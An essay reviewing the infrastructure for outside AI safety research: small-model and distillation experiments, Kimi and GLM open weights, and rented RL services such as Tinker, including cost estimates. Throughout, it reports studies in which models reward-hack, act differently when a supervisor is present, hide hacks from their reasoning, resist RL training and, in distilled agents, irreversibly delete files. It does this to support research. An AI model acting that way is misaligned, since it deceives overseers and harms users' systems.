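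Before RL, models of all four sizes scored near the bottom on both observed reward and hidden score. After RL, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race and a hidden score near zero, where completing laps would earn about 50. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, two of the three 7-billion runs ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The gap between observed reward and hidden score is 15 points at both sizes on these rounded numbers, although Çağatan and Zhao say it narrowed.

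They attribute the result to a failure to explore. The model can read the grid well enough to find a quick reward immediately, and GRPO reinforces that strategy before the model has tried anything better. It didn't help to give credit for individual steps, show the model more of its own history, or add a bonus for less predictable output. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the result.

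These variations all kept the number of rollouts per group at four. If a model would complete laps in 1% of its attempts, a group of four has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.99⁴) of containing such an attempt, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. A developer with more computing power might therefore find the better strategy where Çağatan and Zhao could not, although their models may have completed laps far less often than 1% of the time.

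The prompts also left out the goal, to avoid reminding models of puzzles they might have read about. A model that sees only rewards has little reason to think the goal is to complete laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told the much larger Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without any RL. The reasoning version of that model scored 48 without being told the goal, while GPT-5-mini fell into the back-and-forth loop. The trend from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters would not have predicted the reasoning model's behaviour, though nobody has shown that it would keep completing laps after RL on this reward.

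Another puzzle tests whether an agent avoids a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect, so even a good score can be hard to interpret.

### Copying a stronger agent

Distillation gives a small model skills it might never learn by trial and error. The researchers record a stronger agent's trajectories, meaning its actions together with what it saw before each one, and train the student to reproduce the actions. In its simplest form, training minimises

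loss = −Σ ln p(aₜ | hₜ)

where aₜ is the teacher's action at step t, hₜ is everything that came before it, and p is the probability the student gives to that action.

The distillation loss contains no reward. Suppose a teacher reads a test file and then writes a program that handles only the cases in it. It may have learned this because a grader rewarded it, or picked it up from human code before RL began. The student learns the same thing either way, so researchers can't use the student to find out when the habit appeared, which environment caused it, or whether more RL would strengthen it. They can find out whether the habit survives copying, whether it spreads to new tasks in the student, and whether a proposed fix removes it there. A fix that works on the student may still fail on the teacher, where the habit could be more entrenched.

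Distilled and RL-trained models also differ on ordinary safety measures. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared reasoning models made by distillation, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models stayed closest to the instruction-tuned models on toxicity, but they produced stereotypes on 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-tuned models. They also leaked less private information. A researcher who tested only distilled models would therefore have misjudged the effects of RL.

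Outsiders who want to copy a closed agent face further obstacles. If the developer hides the chain of thought, the student has only the agent's actions to learn from, without the reasoning behind them. The terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic have forbidden customers to use outputs to develop competing models. A small student made for a safety paper would not really compete with theirs, but a group planning to train on thousands of trajectories and release the result would be wise to ask the developer first. Open-weight teachers avoid this problem if their licence allows distillation.

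### Traits that pass through harmless data

A student can also pick up traits that never appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment, in which a teacher told to love cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove everything except the numbers and train a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

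The main condition for a student model to pick up a teacher's hidden traits is that both start from the same base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) states this directly, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports substantially weaker transfer between different models. An outsider who distils a closed frontier agent into an open model usually doesn't meet this condition. The student may copy the agent's visible behaviour but miss a disposition that doesn't show in the trajectories, so failing to find that disposition in the student is weak evidence that the teacher lacks it. An outsider can meet the condition through a developer's hosted fine-tuning service, by training a model on data from another copy of the same model. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models this way.

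In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts on 150 tasks where deletion was correct. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers threw out every plan that contained a destructive word or tool. They trained student agents on the remaining plans and gave them 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The table shows how often each model chose a destructive action first.

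| Teacher | Student | Student before training | Three training runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 16.0% |

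The effect is smaller between Llama and Qwen, at 9 percentage points above the starting rate, and one of the three Qwen students became less destructive. Part of the increase in the table is unrelated to deletion, since a Llama 8B student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks still reached 16.4%, apparently because it learned from the short plans to act immediately instead of investigating.

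Dang and colleagues therefore also ran the agents in an environment where tool calls had real effects and the agents could look around freely. The biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% before training and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible tools. This is good evidence that the trait itself passed from teacher to student. A trial on the more realistic TerminalBench found 2 cases in 26, which could be chance.

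Behaviour that depends on a trigger may not pass from teacher to student during distillation. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete only after a certain phrase, its students did not pick up the behaviour, though the teacher's own tendency to delete was also weaker. A distilled model could therefore easily fail to reproduce misbehaviour that the original agent shows only in rare circumstances.

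Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal transfer is robust. For each block of weights, LoRA trains two narrow matrices and adds their product to the block. The width of these matrices is called the rank. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank 8 means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect faded at higher ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt chose wolves 50% of the time under that prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

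Dang and colleagues trained their student models using LoRA at rank 16, and the students might have inherited less if all the weights had been trained. But Nief and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences in Llama 3.1, the model in which Dang and colleagues found their strongest effect. The two studies may be measuring different things, because plans for using tools resemble the test tasks much more than strings of digits do.

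The method and amount of training also affect what a student model picks up from its teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had the student write its own answers while a misaligned teacher only scored each token. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student imitated the teacher's text. The students had 7 to 14 billion parameters and started from the same model as the teacher. Scoring each token requires the teacher's token probabilities, so researchers can seldom use this method with a closed agent.

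Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, varied the amount of distillation data. When the teacher was instructed to be evil, the student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.7% after 10,000 examples to 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2% for a control. Traits also transferred between model families, though the results were noisier. A small pilot could therefore miss a trait that a company's full dataset would pass on.

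### What small models are good for

The best argument for small models is that researchers can repeat experiments on them. The three student models in the first row of Dang and colleagues' table were trained with the same recipe, yet their rates ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. A group that could do only one run might have reported either a slight effect or an overwhelming one. All of the experiments in that study took about 24 hours on one A100, so a doctoral student could run ten more seeds in a weekend or two.

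Full access to a model also helps. Egan and colleagues' method for finding an unknown inherited trait uses the changes in a student model's weights, which a commercial API doesn't expose. Small-scale work can also show that something is possible. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can learn to resist RL training.

The behaviours that worry safety researchers most may need abilities that small models lack. A model that can't keep track of who is grading it can't plan around the grader, so researchers learn nothing when it behaves well in a test for such planning. Experiments on small models can also mislead researchers about whether a remedy works. Inoculation prompting helped at Anthropic and in Llama 3.3 but not in Olmo 7B, so researchers who had started with Olmo might have abandoned a method that works.

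### Tests for a proxy

Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model organism should match a plausible account of how the target model comes to exist, and note that this can conflict with keeping it cheap. djinn's fine-tuned models don't meet this criterion if the target is an agent that learned to cheat through RL. The gridworld models received the right kind of training, but on tasks very different from an agent's usual work. A distilled student meets the criterion when the target is also distilled, which is increasingly common. Dong and colleagues note that recent model families use distillation to pass reasoning and agent trajectories to cheaper versions.

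A proxy should also be able to find the behaviour unaided. If researchers have to describe the exploit to the model, they are studying the effects of knowing about it, and the mixed results of the AISI and MATS experiments suggest that this difference may matter. Before a long RL run, researchers can sample the untrained model a few thousand times on each task. If it never finds the exploit, a lack of hacking after training probably reflects the model's limited ability. They should also inspect apparent successes, since djinn's weakest model wrote bad code that looked like cheating.

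Results from several model sizes are more persuasive than results from one, provided the tasks and training stay the same and each size has several runs. Dang and colleagues found increases of 34 points at 8 billion parameters, 29 at 14 billion and 16 at 32 billion. These figures don't establish that the increase shrinks as models grow, and they can't be extrapolated to a model with a trillion parameters, because the smallest model is a Llama while the others are Qwens, and the runs at 8 billion varied by more than the whole difference between sizes.

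The most convincing test is to write down a prediction and then check it on a larger model. In research on reward hacking and misalignment, outsiders have mostly done the reverse, trying to replicate on open models what Anthropic had already found in its own. Çağatan and Zhao leave the step from gridworlds to coding agents for later work. One prediction from EleutherAI's result is that, in the first successful hacks of a frontier RL run, most of the reasoning should contain no mention of cheating. A developer could check this by searching its logged rollouts, without training anything.

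## Experiments on large Chinese open-weight models

Some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers may appear only in models too large for a university cluster. The largest downloadable models have lately come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports that Kimi models were the largest open models in nine of the previous twelve months. Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI), use RL to train their models as agents before release. Researchers can therefore download a lab-trained agent and, with enough hardware, train it further.

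### Size, licence and lag

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, according to the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion, with 40 billion active, according to *GLM-5* (2026). Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, with 104 billion active. Moonshot says in its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 performs worse than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but better than every other model the company tested.

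According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot released K3's weights under a licence it wrote itself, not a standard one such as MIT or Apache. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, describes that licence as more restrictive than the terms for the six engineering repositories Moonshot published with the model. A group that wants to distil K3 or publish a retrained copy should read the licence first.

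The best recent measurement of how far open models trail closed ones comes from AISI, the British institute, and covers only cyber skills. Clark summarises it in *Import AI 465*. On 70 tests of narrow skills, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, a simulated network in which a model has to chain many skills into a complete attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

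AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Other estimates are longer: *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites 6 to 12 months, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 figure of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Because these estimates use different tests, the only good evidence that the gap has shrunk is AISI's comparison with its own earlier results. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks, which would make it look closer to the frontier than it is.

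For research on agents, the wider gap on long tasks matters more than the narrow one. The median project in the author survey by Hao and colleagues lasted 123 days, so a study of that length that starts on the day a suitable open model appears would finish roughly 8 to 11 months after the release of the closed model it stands in for. That is still sooner than the reward-seeking study of o3, which came out more than a year after the model. But an open model can match an older Claude at hacking without sharing its tendency to think about graders, which AISI's figures don't measure.

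### How much researchers use them

The evidence doesn't show that these models are the main testbed for outside safety research. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tracked downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for model weights. A month after Kimi K2 Thinking's release, people had downloaded it a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b alone gets more than 3 million downloads a month.

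Download counts are a crude measure of research because they include companies and hobbyists, and one download can serve a whole laboratory. Casper and colleagues say DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible, which download counts would not show. Still, the attempts to reproduce Anthropic's reward-hacking result are consistent with the download figures, since only Yudelson and Ivanov used a large Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

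Golubev and colleagues, EleutherAI, Çağatan and Zhao, and Dang and colleagues all trained smaller Chinese models, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. These few studies on related topics are not a full survey, but they suggest that Chinese models are common in outside research mainly because Qwen comes in sizes people can afford to train. The groups known to have trained a large Kimi model (Surge AI, Redwood Research and the two MATS fellows) had unusual resources or support.

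### What Moonshot and Zhipu disclose

Moonshot publishes the rule by which RL changed K2.5's weights. Slightly simplified, training tries to increase the following quantity for each token the model wrote:

Clip(p / p_old) × (reward − group mean) − τ × (ln(p / p_old))²

Here p is the token's probability under the model being trained, and p_old is its probability under the version that wrote the rollout. Clip drops the first term's effect on a token when the two probabilities differ too much. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with tools. The second term penalises large changes in a token's probability. If the probability doubles, the penalty is τ × 0.48.

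The penalty in the AISI experiments compared the model with its starting point and seems to have trained it to stop announcing hacks in its chain of thought. K2.5's penalty instead compares the model with a recent version of itself, so a change that survives one round becomes part of the baseline for a later one, and the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model back to its original wording.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that K2.5 never announced its hacks, and their own training had no KL penalty either, so the silence needs another explanation. It may come from a rule in Moonshot's training recipe that rewards brevity. In alternate phases of training, once the model solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits a length limit. Moonshot reports that this method shortened the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25 to 30% with little loss in performance.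 A model trained this way might drop any sentence it doesn't need to reach the answer, including one that announces a hack. Testing this would require checkpoints from before and after Moonshot applied the rule.

Moonshot also describes a reward hack from its own training. K2.5 can act as an orchestrator that splits a job among copies of itself, called subagents. At first such a model tends to do everything alone, so Moonshot added a reward for creating subagents:

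total reward = λ₁ × (subagents created) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

With the first bonus alone, the orchestrator could collect reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The second bonus counters this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete, and Moonshot reduces both bonuses to zero during training. A developer's account of a specific exploit in agent training, including the reward that led to it and the fix, is useful to outsiders because they can recreate the situation. But in describing the hack, Moonshot doesn't say how often it happened or whether the model cheated elsewhere.

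| Ingredient of K2.5's training | What Moonshot describes | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Architecture and stages of training | The finished model |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Used some as fixed subagents during RL | None |
| RL method | The full objective, with its settings left as symbols | The formula only |
| Environments | A modular framework that runs up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, and broad types of task | None |
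| Graders | Rules for tasks with checkable answers, models with several rubrics for the rest | None |
| Amount of RL | Curves of accuracy against computing power, with no numbers on the computing axis | None |

K2.5 is less open than K2 in one respect. With *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot released both the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and the finished model. Outside researchers can compare the two to see what the assistant training changed. K2.5 went through another 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, but Moonshot released only the finished model.

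With K3, Moonshot released more of its engineering, including AgentENV, the platform that ran the sandboxes for K3's agent training. According to Open Source For You, AgentENV gives each sandbox its own Linux kernel, network and file system, and anyone may use it under the MIT licence. This could save an outside group months of work on infrastructure, but the group would still need tasks to run in the sandboxes and graders to score the results.

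Zhipu divides GLM-5's RL into three stages: reasoning, then agent tasks, then general behaviour. It uses distillation between stages so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier. If GLM-5 cheated, it could have learned to do so in any stage, and a researcher would need a checkpoint from each stage boundary to find out which.

K3's training history is even harder to trace. According to Diogenes / Oratis, Moonshot used RL to train nine expert models, apparently one for each combination of three domains and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled all nine into the model it released. During distillation, the experts scored text that the released model had generated. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, this method passed on misalignment more strongly than imitation did. So even with K3's weights, outside researchers are studying a model distilled from RL-trained agents,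 and distillation may have weakened or strengthened a trait that RL produced in one of the experts.

### Two outside tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model's weights as still to come, so the institutes presumably worked with the version that Moonshot hosts. One test was a simulated company network that the model had to break into step by step, ending with the theft of data. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* gives the average step that each model reached:

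- 28.5 for the leading American models
- 17 for Kimi K3
- 11 for GLM-5.2, which the institutes had considered the most cyber-capable open model as of June 2026

Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 is further behind than the ratio of 17 to 28.5 suggests. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. This is useful evidence about capability, and gathering it required only the ability to prompt the model, but it doesn't show whether K3 would cheat or deceive when nobody tells it to attack anything.

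*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) looked at behaviour more broadly, including honesty, misalignment and awareness of being tested. It compared Moonshot's hosted K3 with the public weights running on another company's servers. Because the weights are public, an auditor can run the model without the provider's filter. But the hosted version had reasoning on and the other had it off, so a difference between them could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host. Running the public weights with reasoning on would have separated the effect of reasoning from that of the filter.

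If K3 recognises a well-known test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Researchers with the weights could suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and measure how much its behaviour changes, which they can't do with a closed model.

### What a finished model brings with it

Outside researchers who start with Kimi or GLM are using a model whose developer has only partly described how it was trained. For K2.5, Moonshot used models as graders across chat, coding and search tasks, with rubrics for qualities such as helpfulness and close attention to instructions. It used several rubrics at once to make reward hacking harder. This might help explain why K2.5 was slow to learn hacking in the MATS experiment and why Redwood's reward-hacking version of it showed little reward-seeking. It is equally possible that the settings were wrong for a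 model of that size.

Starting from a base model avoids some of this. The *INTELLECT-3 Technical Report* describes how the American company Prime Intellect used fine-tuning and large-scale RL to train an agent from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller relative of GLM-5. Prime Intellect published the whole recipe and its training framework, so outsiders know how the model was trained after the base stage. They know less about the earlier training. Zhipu trains its GLM base models for a period on long documents and agent data, so even the base version may have learned behaviors from other agents' recorded work.

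Some of those habits could come from American models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Moonshot may have distilled K3 from closed models, because K3 is weak in cyber tasks and mathematics but scores well on popular benchmarks. This is conjecture, since tuning to benchmarks or spending less training on cyber tasks would produce the same pattern. For K2.5, Moonshot says it generated the fine-tuning examples with its own earlier Kimi models and in-house experts, though readers can't check this.

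Distillation would matter most to a researcher studying where a trait came from. If K3's outputs discuss graders much as Claude's do, RL may have produced the habit separately in each model, or K3 may have acquired it from Claude through distillation. Hidden traits are less likely to have transferred, because they pass mainly between models that share a base model.

Political censorship is a more visible complication. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking censors heavily in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A test of honesty could therefore give different results in different languages for reasons unrelated to reward hacking or scheming. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by keeping politics out of their tasks. They could also use the censorship to test methods for finding hidden behaviour, since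 it is a realistic example of behaviour that a developer trained in and that depends on the language of the prompt.

Despite these complications, researchers can still compare a model before and after their own training. The effects of Moonshot's training were already present in K2.5 when the MATS run began, so they can't by themselves explain a change during the run. They can still make the model more or less susceptible to change, so one null result on Kimi is weak evidence about other models.

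### Hardware and the alternatives

Only a small share of a model's parameters are active at any moment, which saves computation, but all of them have to be in memory. The table shows how much memory several models need for standard training, at 16 bytes per parameter, and how many 80-gigabyte GPUs it takes just to hold their weights at 4 bits each, the compressed format in which Moonshot distributes K3. Generating rollouts takes additional memory.

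| Model | Parameters | GPUs to hold the weights | GPUs for standard training | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 18 | 560 | Finished weights, sandbox platform |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 7 | 208 | Finished weights |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 5 | 149 | Weights and code |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 24 | Finished weights |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 1 | 14 | Finished weights |
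| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 1 | 7 | Weights, checkpoints from every stage, RL method and prompts |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | 1 | 4 | Weights, checkpoints from every major stage, code and data mixtures |

The typical academic with four GPUs can't load K2.5 and could fully train only the smallest model in the table. LoRA reduces the hardware needed, but Mehta and colleagues still used 64 H200s for a Kimi model of K2.5's size. Dell's model hub page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists one compatible Dell server, built on Nvidia's B300 chips. A group without such a machine can use a paid service to train some of these models.

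The models whose training is easiest to trace are also the weakest agents. Moonshot reports that K2.5 solves 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 80.9% it lists for Claude Opus 4.5. Golubev and colleagues, who controlled every step of their RL, brought Qwen2.5-72B to 39%. The K2.5 and Qwen scores come from different scaffolds, and K2.5, the newer model, may have seen the fixes to the benchmark's problems, which come from public projects. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

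For most questions, a non-Chinese model is the better choice. Olmo 3 suits studies of when a trait appears during training, because its checkpoints are public. GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack more reliably than Kimi in the MATS runs and needs about a ninth of the memory. Llama 3.3 showed the clearest misalignment of the open models. A large Kimi or GLM is worth using when the behaviour being studied requires an agent that can work for hours or keep track of who is judging it.

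### Dependence on the next release

Researchers who have downloaded a model can keep it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can't take back an open one. Casper and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss, because its weights are public. Irreversible release is the central problem with open weights for anyone worried about misuse, but it also means that other groups can repeat an experiment on exactly the same version of K2.5 years later.

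The next model may stay closed or come with less material for researchers to study. Moonshot has no obligation to keep releasing weights, and it has already gone from releasing both the base and finished versions of K2 to releasing only the finished version of K2.5. A research programme that needs a near-frontier agent every year depends on the commercial plans of a few companies.

Governments could also restrict the use of these models. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, recounts that in July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter urging the US Congress not to limit open models prematurely. Several of these companies have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Meta has released its own.

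The case for restricting open models is that anyone can strip their safeguards and nobody can monitor their use. Clark argues that most AI policy assumes AI comes from a few companies whose services a government can influence, and that models like K3 break this assumption. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose tiers of openness, in which developers open a model further only after showing that they can manage the risks.

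Tse and colleagues reply that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and test attacks with the same tools attackers have. Three of the contributors work for Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, so they have an interest in the answer. Tse and colleagues nevertheless accept that developers should set stricter capability limits for open releases than for closed ones. They note that the largest models need so much hardware and expertise that the danger comes mainly from well-funded groups. The same requirements keep most academics from training these models.

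Tiers apply to developers before release and could include early access for outside researchers. Universities and cloud companies would obey an American ban on using Chinese models, but Moonshot could still publish them, and criminals and people not subject to the ban could still download them. Unless the ban exempted research, American safety researchers would lose access to the strongest agents they can train.

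## Rented reinforcement learning services

A few companies keep large open-weight models on their own GPUs and let customers train them over the internet, charging for the text that the model reads, writes and learns from. Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by Mira Murati, launched one of the first such services, Tinker, in October 2025. A group without the hardware to host a trillion-parameter model can use Tinker to train one with reinforcement learning.

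### One training step on Tinker

The researcher writes a Python script that runs on an ordinary computer without GPU. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes the four calls that do most of the work: `sample`, `forward_backward`, `optim_step` and `save_state`. The service holds the original model fixed and trains a LoRA adapter on top of it. For a coding agent, one step of RL goes roughly like this:

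1. The script picks a batch of tasks and opens a sandbox for each rollout.
2. It calls `sample`, and the service returns the model's next action. The script carries out the action in the sandbox, adds the result to the transcript and calls `sample` again, until the rollout ends.
3. The researcher's grader scores the rollouts, and the script turns the scores into advantages, for instance with the GRPO formula.
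4. The script calls `forward_backward` with the transcripts, the advantages and a loss function. The service works out the gradient.
5. The script calls `optim_step`, and the service uses the gradient to change the adapter.
6. Every so often, the script calls `save_state` to store a checkpoint.

The next step begins with the updated adapter. A simple loss function for step 4, summed over the tokens the model wrote, is

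loss = −A × p / p_old

where A is the rollout's advantage, and p and p_old are the token's probabilities under the current adapter and under the one that wrote the rollout. A researcher who wants to know whether a KL penalty teaches a model to hack without mentioning it, as the AISI experiments suggested, can add the penalty to this line and run the script again.

The script also contains the tasks and the grader, so researchers know what the model was rewarded for. They can save checkpoints as often as they like, remove an environment and retrain, or repeat the run with another seed. Because the models are open-weight, researchers can read the whole chain of thought. Thinking Machines also lets customers download the trained weights, so a group with a few GPUs can train GPT-OSS 120B on Tinker and then study its internal activity on their own hardware.

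Researchers still have to run the sandboxes themselves. A batch of 64 tasks with eight rollouts each needs 512 sandboxes, run all at once or in turns. The machine in *SWE-MiniSandbox* ran 128 at a time.

### OpenAI's service and its closure

OpenAI sold a simpler form of RL, but on a closed model. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers upload tasks and define a grader, which can be a text-matching check, another model, or a combination. The platform then samples several answers to each task, scores them with the grader and updates the weights. Customers can adjust a few settings and test checkpoints, but they can't write their own loss function or download the trained model.

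The only model OpenAI offered for this was o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. A safety researcher could still have learned something from it, for example by training it with a flawed grader and testing what else changed as it learned to exploit the flaw. But the researcher could not have read its reasoning, which OpenAI hides. OpenAI also screens training data automatically before a job starts, and might reject tasks built to reward cheating.

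OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the dates on which the company is withdrawing the service:

- On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that o4-mini and every fine-tuned copy of it would shut down on October 23.
- On May 7, it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it.
- On July 2, it stopped taking jobs from organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers lose the ability to start new jobs.

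The service could apply RL only to o4-mini, so RL there effectively ends on October 23, although other fine-tuning continues for some customers until January. The announcement covers self-serve fine-tuning, so OpenAI could still train a model for an outside group by private arrangement.

When a provider shuts down a model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments that depend on it. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. After that, other researchers won't be able to query the models in which Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning, or make new ones the same way.

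Microsoft has also sold RL on o4-mini through its Foundry platform. On April 16, six days before OpenAI announced o4-mini's shutdown, Microsoft (2026) said customers could now train the model from 13 of its cloud regions. It advised them to start with o4-mini and then move to larger models, which it didn't name. It is unclear whether Foundry still offers RL on any closed model since OpenAI withdrew o4-mini, so a group planning a long project can't count on it.

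Microsoft's advice to customers has a section on the warning signs of reward hacking, including scores that rise while the visible quality of the output falls and tool calls that satisfy the grader without making sense. The company evidently expects ordinary businesses to run into the problem.

### The price of a run

Suppose a group wants to train an agent for 200 steps. Each step uses 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task, and each rollout is 20,000 tokens long. That comes to

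64 × 8 × 20,000 × 200 = 2.05 billion tokens

in 102,400 rollouts. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists separate prices for reading input, generating text and training. In late 2026, generating a million tokens with GPT-OSS 120B costs $0.84 and training on them costs $0.737. If the model writes all 20,000 tokens itself, the run costs 2,048 × ($0.84 + $0.737), or about $3,200. Tool output counts as input, which is cheaper, so this part of the estimate is slightly high.

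It leaves out rereading, however. Each time the agent takes a turn, the script sends the service the whole transcript so far. With a transcript of L tokens spread evenly over T turns, the model reads

L × (T − 1) / 2

tokens of old text. For 20,000 tokens in 40 turns, this is 390,000 tokens, almost 20 times the length of the rollout. Tinker charges a fifth of the usual input price or less for text that is still in its cache, a store of recently processed prompts. The table shows how much this matters.

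| Model | Generating and training | Rereading, all from the cache | Total | Total if nothing is cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $2,100 | $1,600 | $3,700 | $9,900 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $3,200 | $2,600 | $5,900 | $16,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $21,200 | $17,600 | $38,800 | $109,200 |
| GLM-5.3 | $54,700 | $30,200 | $84,900 | $205,700 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $116,700 | $47,900 | $164,700 | $356,400 |

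The cost of a real run will fall between the last two columns, because new tool output is never in the cache the first time. A scaffold that shortens or rewrites the agent's history will raise the cost, because the cache works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same.

Training costs rise faster than task length. If the rollouts grow to 100,000 tokens in 200 turns, each has five times as much text but requires about 25 times as much rereading. GPT-OSS 120B then also needs Tinker's longer context setting, which triples the price of training. Even with perfect caching, the run costs about $100,000, 17 times as much as before. Safety researchers most want to study agents that work for hours, and these are expensive to train even on rented services.

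These figures exclude sandboxes, model graders, failed runs and staff, but they do show that short experiments on a mid-sized model are affordable. The 40-run comparison that could help explain why attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result conflict includes 20 runs on GPT-OSS 120B. At the batch size used here, those 20 runs would cost around $14,000 if 24 steps were enough, as they were for Jose and Stastny, and about $117,000 at 200 steps.

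Groups training a small model may save money by renting GPUs directly. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented A100 cost about $0.09 per million tokens, when Tinker charged $0.40. He estimates that renting the hardware is cheaper if the group keeps its GPU above 40 to 50% utilisation. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, and his example is supervised fine-tuning, so it leaves out the cost of generating rollouts. His concession that Tinker is the better choice for very large models is more persuasive, because it goes against his employer's interest.

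### When LoRA is good enough

Thinking Machines argues that LoRA performs as well as full training in many important cases, especially in RL. Its main evidence is its own study, *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and colleagues, 2025). According to Huynh's summary, LoRA matches full training if the adapter covers every layer of the model and has enough trainable parameters to hold the information in the data. Hugging Face reproduced the result and reported that LoRA used about two thirds as much computing power as full training. LoRA falls behind when the model has to absorb a lot of new material, as in continued pretraining.

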